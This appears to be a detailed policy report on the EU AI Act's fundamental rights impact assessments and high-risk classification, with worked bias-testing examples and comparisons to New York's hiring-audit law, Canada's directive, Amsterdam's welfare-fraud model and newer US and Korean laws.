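| Effective remedy (47) | Claimants cannot challenge a flag that nobody explains | High, high | Written reasons, a named contact and an appeal | Low, high |

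The loss of income is very severe because these households have few savings, and a late payment does not reverse an eviction. It is also very likely because, under the original plan, every household that the tool wrongly flags would lose income.

After the provider changes the inputs, the city repeats the test. The tool now finds 224 problem claims and wrongly flags 776 sound ones. It wrongly flags 4.5% of sound claims from disabled people and 3.8% of those from everyone else. The gap is much smaller than before, but the test included only 490 sound claims from disabled people, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. Mantelero recommends recording this kind of uncertainty and how far the experts agree.

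The city also needs to know what it would gain from the tool. Its caseworkers currently choose 1,000 claims a year to investigate and find problems in 150. With the revised tool, they would find problems in 74 more and spare 74 households a needless investigation. If the caseworkers already did as well as the tool, the city would have no good reason to accept the remaining risk to disabled claimants.

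The city rejects the original plan and approves a one-year trial of the revised one. A named director must stop the trial if, in any quarter, the system wrongly flags disabled people at more than one and a half times the rate for others. Even a careful test on past claims can miss problems that appear in live use, as Amsterdam found with its welfare-fraud model.

### What the Fundamental Rights Agency found in interviews

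Deployers may not know which rights to look for. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and member states, interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts working on asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits. The systems they discussed were in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain or Sweden. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that none of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, although some also looked for bias.

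The gaps often concerned the rights closest to the interviewees' own work. No interviewee in education mentioned the right to education, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Interviewees were more aware of discrimination than those in FRA's 2020 study, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments or safeguards.

Many relied on human oversight to reduce risk. One interviewee who worked on a system for social insurance applications called it decision support, but acknowledged that an official might just press the button and accept its suggestion. FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, because people tend to trust a system's output too much and have biases of their own. In the city's case, the second officer will add little protection if both officers assume the tool is usually right.

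Interviewees also disagreed about whether their systems were high-risk, sometimes about the same system. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, which is not a test in the Act. Such mistakes matter for Article 27 because a system that its provider wrongly classifies as low-risk may never receive a FRIA.

The study is small, and FRA carried out the interviews before the duty applied and before any template existed, so it cannot show how well deployers will perform once both are in place. Practice may improve, since several interviewees asked for templates and training and many were optimistic about the Act. But the findings suggest that if deployers only have to list the rights at stake on a form, many of the lists will be incomplete.

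### Is the duty too light?

The main objection to Article 27 is that it leaves deployers to judge themselves. They must notify an authority, but the authority does not have to approve the assessment. Deployers do not have to consult the people affected or publish the full document. The recitals say only that deployers "could" involve representatives of those people, independent experts and civil society organisations. In the city's case, Article 27 would not have expressly prohibited the original plan, under which 760 households would have wrongly lost six weeks' income. Mantelero argues that deployers must act on what they find because the Charter protects the rights at stake, but a claimant might need a lawyer to argue this.

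The objection about publication is partly overstated, because public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. But entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are not public, and private banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers. A summary may also omit the error rates and assumptions that an outsider would need to challenge a decision.

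Supporters of a light duty can argue that authorities would struggle to administer a stronger one. Thousands of towns, schools and agencies may need FRIAs, and FRA reports that some data protection authorities already lack the resources for their work. If every FRIA needed approval, authorities might cause long delays or approve forms they had barely read. Officials might then treat the approval as proof that a system was safe.

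Other laws restrict what deployers can do. Discrimination law applies to the city whatever the result of its FRIA, and the GDPR requires it to consult the data protection authority if its DPIA shows a high remaining risk. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can see documents required by the AI Act if they need them for their work. Under the 2026 amendment, they request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. In some situations they can also ask the authority to organise technical tests of a system. These powers are useful mainly when someone already suspects a problem.

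Cost is a convincing argument against requiring approval of every FRIA, but a much weaker one against requiring consultation and publication. The city could have learned from a few meetings with disabled claimants that illness causes missed appointments, before it spent money on testing. Publication would cost little because the city must send the completed template to an authority anyway, and it could withhold details that would help people commit fraud. Cities can take both steps voluntarily, but none of the deployers in FRA's study assessed fundamental rights in a structured way before the law required it, so there is little reason to expect that many will.

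## What happened where assessments and audits were made compulsory

Deployers in the EU will not have to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments until December 2027, so the evidence on compulsory assessment comes from elsewhere. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and Canada's federal departments have had to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019. Amsterdam's case differs because the city tested a welfare-fraud model far more thoroughly than New York's law would have required, then let journalists examine the results.

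### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

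The audit covers only sex and race. For each group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants whom the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the share for the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.9. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, although the employer may then face a claim under discrimination law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

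*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied how much of this information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found, emailed the employers, and ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) had published a notice.

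The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it left out much of the city's labour market. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### Why a missing audit proves little

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Suppose two banks buy the same CV-ranking software. The bank that gives the ranking 60% of the weight in its decisions needs an audit, while the bank that gives it 30%, less than it gives to interviews, does not. Each bank decides for itself whether it needs an audit and does not have to report that decision to anyone.

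An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations, including that the employer has no tool that the law covers, has never heard of the law, or paid for an audit and decided to withhold it. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

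One of the others replied that it uses such tools elsewhere but avoids them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also describes employers that gave up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law has therefore changed some employers' behaviour. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replace the software may also be biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

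### What the published audits contain

The audits that employers did publish looked favourable at first. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first counts individual ratios and the second counts audits, each of which may contain many ratios.

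Employers may also have published mainly their better results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors thought many tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense, because one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

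Missing data is another problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose the tool in the earlier example selected 90 of 200 women, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If they were all women whom the tool selected, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that it is extreme to assume everyone with missing data belongs to one group. Under the milder assumption that people with missing data resemble the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been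 below 0.8.

About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of actual job applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, so a company can publish an audit whose data includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from that company.

### Enforcement that waits for complaints

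The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so checking them could not reveal employers that had illegally published nothing.

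The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a firm that sells bias audits. Applicants who do not know that software ranked them also have little reason to complain. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

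The department replied that it saw no sign of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The studies of Local Law 144 predate these changes, so they show only how the law worked with weak enforcement.

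### Canada's compliance record

Canada avoids one of New York's problems by collecting its assessments in one place, the Open Government Portal. They include assessments of a mental health benefit for veterans and of the proof-of-vaccination feature in ArriveCAN, the border app used during the pandemic. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the federal employment and transport agencies have also completed assessments.

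The portal shows which departments published an assessment, but not which ones failed to publish a required one. A missing entry may mean that a department has no automated decision system, has one still in development, or has ignored the rule. In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, with more than 400 entries, but many of those systems need no assessment because they do not help make decisions about people. There is therefore no reliable figure for how many Canadian systems lack a required assessment. New York City also has incomplete knowledge of its own software, because it relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

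Canada's own reviews have focused on the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, lists the directive's scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The revision in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* requires departments to publish on the portal before a system goes into production. The directive imposes no fines, so the main pressure on a late department comes from the Secretariat and from outsiders who notice that it hasn't published.

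### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department spent several years on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject more of those it investigated and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project and consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised it.

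The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background. If the score was above 0.56, the application went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The model was trained on past investigations, and more than half of those cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

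The city's tests showed how much a model's apparent fairness can depend on the measure used. The table gives four measures for the original model, taken from the methodology in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
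| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, a model generally cannot be equal on all of these measures at once, so someone has to choose between them.

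Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality, and it was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the city's caseworkers had been. The developers then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the nationality gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

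The city was confident enough to begin a live pilot. It wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could select cases to investigate better than an employee could.

From June to August 2023, the model screened all incoming applications, and its flags led to real investigations. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. Investigations increased, but flagged applications were about as likely to deserve one as under the old process. The threshold was probably too low, which the city could have corrected, but the new pattern of bias is harder to explain.

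The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and it ended the whole project in autumn 2024. The model was biased and no more effective than the caseworkers, and the project faced growing political pressure.

### Was Amsterdam a success for assessment?

Without the tests, Amsterdam might have deployed the original model and kept it for years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Most supporters of assessment would be pleased that Amsterdam found a serious bias before it harmed anyone, measured the corrected model in use and then stopped using it.

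But the assessment before launch mistakenly supported a pilot in which the city investigated people who had done nothing wrong, and it did not predict which groups would be worst affected. The city went ahead even though the welfare recipients had opposed the project from an early stage. It is also hard to know how much the bias results contributed to the decision to stop, since a model that saved no work would have been difficult to defend even if it had been fair.

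The data also has weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The tests did not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results. During the pilot the model completely replaced the old process, so there was no comparison group of applicants screened by caseworkers over the same months.

Amsterdam is best seen as a success for monitoring and a warning about assessments made before launch. The live data was decisive, but it was useful only because the city had limited the pilot to three months and was willing to abandon a project it had spent years on. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) completed before first use, with no fixed date for a review, could easily have stopped at the reassuring results on past applications.

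### Newer laws in Colorado, California and South Korea

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required companies that used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to assess the AI's impact every year. The law was due to take effect in February 2026 and was then postponed to 30 June, but it faced a federal legal challenge and strong criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

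The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the general duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must instead inform people about automated decisions and keep records. Colorado's original assessment requirement therefore never applied to any system, so it provides no evidence on whether assessments work. It does show that industry opposition can defeat such a requirement before anyone has tested it.

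California requires risk assessments under its privacy regulations, which are separate from its law on frontier models. Since 1 January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy law have had to assess risks before they start certain activities, such as selling personal data or using automated technology for significant decisions about people. They have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began earlier. They must also send summary information to the California Privacy Protection Agency, and an executive must attest to it under penalty of perjury. The first submissions are due by 1 April 2028. The agency can also demand the full assessment.

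The rule on automated decisions applies only when the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A company can avoid it by having a person review each result, if that person understands the output and has the authority to change the decision. This test is stricter than New York's, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the output. But the company still applies the test to itself, and the agency will not receive a filing from a company that wrongly decides it is exempt.

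South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. Companies must check whether their systems qualify and can ask the science ministry to confirm, which could settle some of the doubts about coverage that remain under New York's law. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is weak because companies need only "endeavour" to meet it. The main incentive to do an assessment is commercial, since public bodies must give preference to assessed products.

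| | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Technology "materially influences" such a decision | Listed uses of personal data, including automated decisions | High-impact AI in listed fields |
| Assessor | The company using the system | No impact assessment | The business itself | The AI company |
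| Publication | Not compulsory; attorney general could demand the assessment | None | Not compulsory; summary goes to the privacy agency | Not compulsory |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional | None for a missing assessment; 30 million won for some other breaches |
| Status in December 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | In force, with later deadlines for older activities | In force; fines suspended for at least a year |

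None of the three places requires an independent assessor or publication of the full assessment, so outsiders will have less to examine than they do in New York.

### Design features and measured results

The places differ too much for a firm comparison, but the New York studies suggest several features of a law that probably affect compliance. The most important is whether an outsider can check that the law applies to a given tool. If the law had covered every tool that ranks job applicants, whatever weight the employer gave the ranking, a student who found such a tool in use but no audit could have reported a violation. To be enforceable, such a rule would also have to cover some tools that have little influence on decisions.

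A central public archive would also help. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all and keep the old versions. Canada's portal and the EU database for high-risk systems partly serve this purpose.

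An archive does not prevent selective publication. As long as publishing a bad result hurts an employer and hiding it is easy, employers with the worst tools have the strongest reason not to publish. A regulator could offset this by inspecting employers that publish nothing, but New York's regulator has declined to search for violations systematically. Higher fines alone would change little, because an employer that expects no inspection can ignore them.

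Even full compliance would not show that the duty had reduced harm. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring. To find out, they would need hiring outcomes from before and after July 2023, including from employers that published nothing. Canada's questionnaire records the effects officials expect, so it cannot show whether fewer people were wrongly refused a benefit. Amsterdam came closest to measuring harm because it counted wrongful flags, but that count excludes the distress of a home visit.

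The EU still has time to collect better evidence. If public bodies record how many people they wrongly refuse or investigate before December 2027, researchers will have a baseline for judging FRIAs. Reconstructing that baseline after the duty applies will be much harder.

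## Which AI systems are high-risk and what their providers must show

The EU's AI Act classifies a system before anyone uses it, mainly by the purpose for which the provider offers it. New York's audit law, by contrast, covers a hiring tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight. Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need outside approval, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III.

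Suppose a software company has built a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their CV and their answers to an online questionnaire, then shortlists the top fifth for the recruiter. A bank and a city council both want to buy it.

### Safety components and products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, which deal with lifts, toys, medical devices and other goods, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also be legally required to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. AI that decides when to apply a lift's emergency brake meets both conditions.

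A safety component is a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Under the narrower definition in the 2026 amendment, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

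Lift software that sends cars to the busiest floors is not a safety component if a failure would only keep people waiting, but it is one if a fault could open the doors onto an empty shaft, whatever the manufacturer calls it. The new wording therefore mainly helps manufacturers that can show a failure would be harmless. The amendment also excludes products that need outside approval only for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference.

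The applicant-ranking tool is not part of any such product, so its classification depends on Annex III.

### The eight areas of Annex III

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating |
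| Employment | Recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

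Annex III gives an exhaustive list of specific uses within each of these areas, so a system is not high-risk merely because someone uses it in one of them. For example, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses under conditions set in the Act.

The relevant use is recruitment, which includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a tool that scores and ranks applicants as an example of a high-risk system. The tool remains high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

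Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation taken together. A general-purpose assistant that its provider advertises as suitable for any office task may count as high-risk if ranking applicants is a feasible and foreseeable use. According to the European Commission, excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this classification if the advertising promotes them.

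If a provider has clearly excluded recruitment as a use of its assistant and an employer sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider doesn't have to help the employer comply if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### The status of the guidelines

The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February, and the delay helped speed the postponement of the high-risk rules through the legislature, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the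 final text by the end of the year.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still influence how national authorities read Article 6. They cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements.

Businesses want changes to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports complaints that the draft leaves legal uncertainty and could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), says the draft's broad reading of the condition about outside approval would cover more products than many businesses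 had assumed. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the draft defines "safety component" under the AI Act independently of the definitions in product laws.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it does no more than one of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as confirming with an official register that an applicant is a qualified lawyer
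- (b) improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the wording of a recruiter's report
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- (d) prepare for an assessment, for example by putting information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search

The European Commission reads these grounds narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. To qualify for an exception, a system must fit one of the four grounds; it is not enough for the provider to argue that the system is low-risk. A system that fits one of the grounds does not face a separate risk test, although it may still pose some risk.

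The applicant-ranking tool meets none of the conditions for exemption. Scoring is a value judgement, so it is more than a procedural task, and a recommendation about a particular applicant is more than preparation. The tool would be high-risk in any case because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that does so never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate such things as people's behaviour, reliability or performance at work. Software that checks recruiters' past decisions for inconsistency also loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

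The company might sell the tool in two parts, one that organises the CVs and one that ranks them. The first part could be exempt as a separate product. But if it feeds the ranking, the draft guidelines treat the two as a single high-risk system. They treat AI agents that work together for a high-risk purpose the same way.

### Providers as judges of their own exemption

A provider decides for itself whether its system is high-risk. If it decides that the system is not, it avoids all the requirements for high-risk systems, and its customers avoid their own duties, including any fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The provider therefore benefits from reading the rules generously, but a mistake can harm applicants, who may never learn that the system exists. In interviews by the Fundamental Rights Agency, people working on the same system disagreed about its classification, which suggests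 that honest mistakes will also be common.

Defenders of the exemption can point out that providers must document their use of it. Before selling the system, a provider must record the system's intended purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which ground for exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must then register the system in the EU database. A market surveillance authority can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Approving every exemption in advance would take a great deal of staff time, much of it spent on simple tools such as interview-scheduling software.

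This reply is fairly convincing for exemptions that appear in the database. An EU authority can pick 50 entries and ask for the files, whereas New York has no list of employers that decided the law did not cover them. The reply does not work for a provider that decides its product was never on the Annex III list, because that provider has nothing to register and the authority must find the product by other means. Small differences in use can determine whether a product is on the list. A tool that recommends vacancies to a jobseeker is outside it if only the jobseeker sees the results, but a tool that ranks the same person for an employer is on it.

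### What the provider must produce

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. They specify in some detail what work the provider must do, but rarely how good the result must be. Either the provider or a notified body checks compliance, depending on the system.

| Article | What the provider must produce | Wording that leaves the threshold open |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | A documented process for finding, testing and reducing risks | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |
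| 10: Data | Suitable datasets, and checks for bias and gaps | "Sufficiently representative" |
| 11: Documentation | A file with the contents in Annex IV | "Clear and comprehensive" |
| 12: Logging | A system that records events automatically | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
| 13: Instructions | Information on how to use the system and what its limits are | "Sufficiently transparent" |
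| 14: Human oversight | Controls that let a person override or stop the system | "Commensurate with the risks" |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Declared accuracy, and protection against errors and attacks | "Appropriate level" |

The Act's wording is broad partly because the same articles cover exam marking, border control and surgical robots. Legislators left the detail to harmonised standards. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, and it deals with quality management.

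**Risk management.** The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. In the example, the company should expect some recruiters to reject everyone below the shortlist without reading their applications. The provider must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then add controls for what it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It chooses its own metrics and thresholds but must do so before testing, so it cannot run a bias test and then decide that the gap it found is small enough.

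Article 10 requires the provider to record where the data came from, how staff prepared it and what assumptions they made. This matters because the ranking tool learned from past hiring decisions. If recruiters used to reject people with career breaks, the model will probably do the same. The provider must also take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. A tool trained on applications to German banks may rank applicants to a Portuguese council poorly.

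The technical documentation required by Annex IV covers the system's design, its data, the risk management process, test reports signed and dated by the responsible staff, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. It must also state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom customers are meant to use it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to slightly larger companies. Notified bodies must accept the simplified form. Authorities can see the documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it.

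**Logging.** The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people at a distance. The ranking tool's log could record which version of the model scored an applicant and whether the recruiter opened the applications near the bottom of the list. A log that recorded only the time of each search would be little help to an applicant who wants to know why they ranked 190th.

**Instructions.** The provider must tell deployers how accurate the system is, in what circumstances it may cause harm and how to interpret its output. It must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so deployers may receive less detail than the Annex IV file contains. In the benefits example, the city had this problem when its provider gave no error rates for disabled people.

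**Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. For example, the company could hide the scores until a recruiter has read a random sample of applications, but it cannot ensure that the bank's recruiters have enough time to read them.

**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The provider must declare an accuracy level, but Article 15 sets no minimum. Systems that keep learning need protection against feedback loops, which would arise here if the tool learned from hires it had recommended. The provider must also guard against manipulation, such as applicants hiding text in a CV to raise their score. Under the amendment, a system covered by the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement if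 it satisfies certain conditions in that act.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which covers the company's procedures more than its product. The company needs written rules on design, testing, data, incident reports and staff responsibilities. If it releases a new model every month, for example, the rules should specify who repeats the bias test and who can block the release. A small company may have a simpler system, but it must still do everything needed to make its product comply.

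### A bias test for the ranking tool

The company tests the tool on 6,000 past applications that it did not use in training. Two experienced recruiters have already read each one, without seeing the applicant's name, and agreed on whether the person was suitable. The tool then shortlists the top 1,200. Before the test, the company decided that the shares of suitable men and suitable women on the shortlist should differ by no more than ten percentage points.

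The first version fails by a wide margin because it deducts points for gaps in employment, which are more common among women. The company removes that input, retrains the model and tests it on a new set of 6,000 applications with the same make-up.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each test | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Suitable applicants | 900 | 600 |
| First version: all shortlisted | 828 (23.0%) | 372 (15.5%) |
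| First version: suitable applicants shortlisted | 630 (70%) | 300 (50%) |
| Revised version: all shortlisted | 780 (21.7%) | 420 (17.5%) |
| Revised version: suitable applicants shortlisted | 585 (65%) | 348 (58%) |

The gap has fallen from 20 points to seven, which meets the company's threshold. The impact ratio, the measure used in New York, has risen from 0.67 to 0.81. That just passes the American four-fifths rule, which has no legal force in the EU.

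Both results are less certain than they look. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from two to 12 points, so it may exceed the threshold. The test also assumes that the two recruiters judged suitability fairly. If they too undervalued people with career breaks, the table understates the harm.

Testing smaller groups is harder. Suppose the second set includes 60 suitable applicants who have said that they are disabled, and the tool shortlists 33 of them, or 55%. Their true rate could be from about 42% to 68%, so the result is weak evidence of whether the tool treats them worse than others. Article 10 does not specify how many people a test needs.

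Information about disability is also sensitive health data. Under Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, the company may use such data to look for bias only under the same strict conditions as the city in the benefits example. It must record why other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also must not give other parties access to the data, which protects applicants but could make it hard for an independent researcher to repeat the test.

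### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Suppose customers use the revised tool on 100,000 applications a year, with the same proportions as in the test. Suitable women would submit 10,000 of these, and the tool would shortlist 5,800 of them. At the men's rate, it would shortlist 6,500. The seven-point gap would therefore keep about 700 suitable women off a shortlist every year.

The company could reduce that number further with a third version of the model, which shortlists 60% of suitable applicants of each sex. Compared with the revised version, it would shortlist 200 more suitable women a year and 750 fewer suitable men, so employers would see 550 fewer suitable people overall. Article 9 requires the company to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It does not specify whether equal treatment justifies shortlisting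 550 fewer suitable people, or whether 700 women is too many.

A numerical limit in the law would not necessarily be better. A limit that makes sense for a shortlist may be far too lenient for an asylum decision, and companies would have little reason to improve a tool that already passed. If the limit were the four-fifths rule, the revised tool would pass with a ratio of 0.81, and the 700 women would have no grounds for complaint under that rule.

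The more serious weakness is that the people who bear the risk have no say in the judgement. The provider wants to sell the tool and can keep its threshold and reasons in a file that applicants never see. Requiring providers to publish both would leave the law as flexible as it is now and let outsiders object to a poor choice.

A court could also rule that using the tool is unlawful because of a gap that the provider had accepted. Under EU equality law, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

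### An impact assessment by the provider

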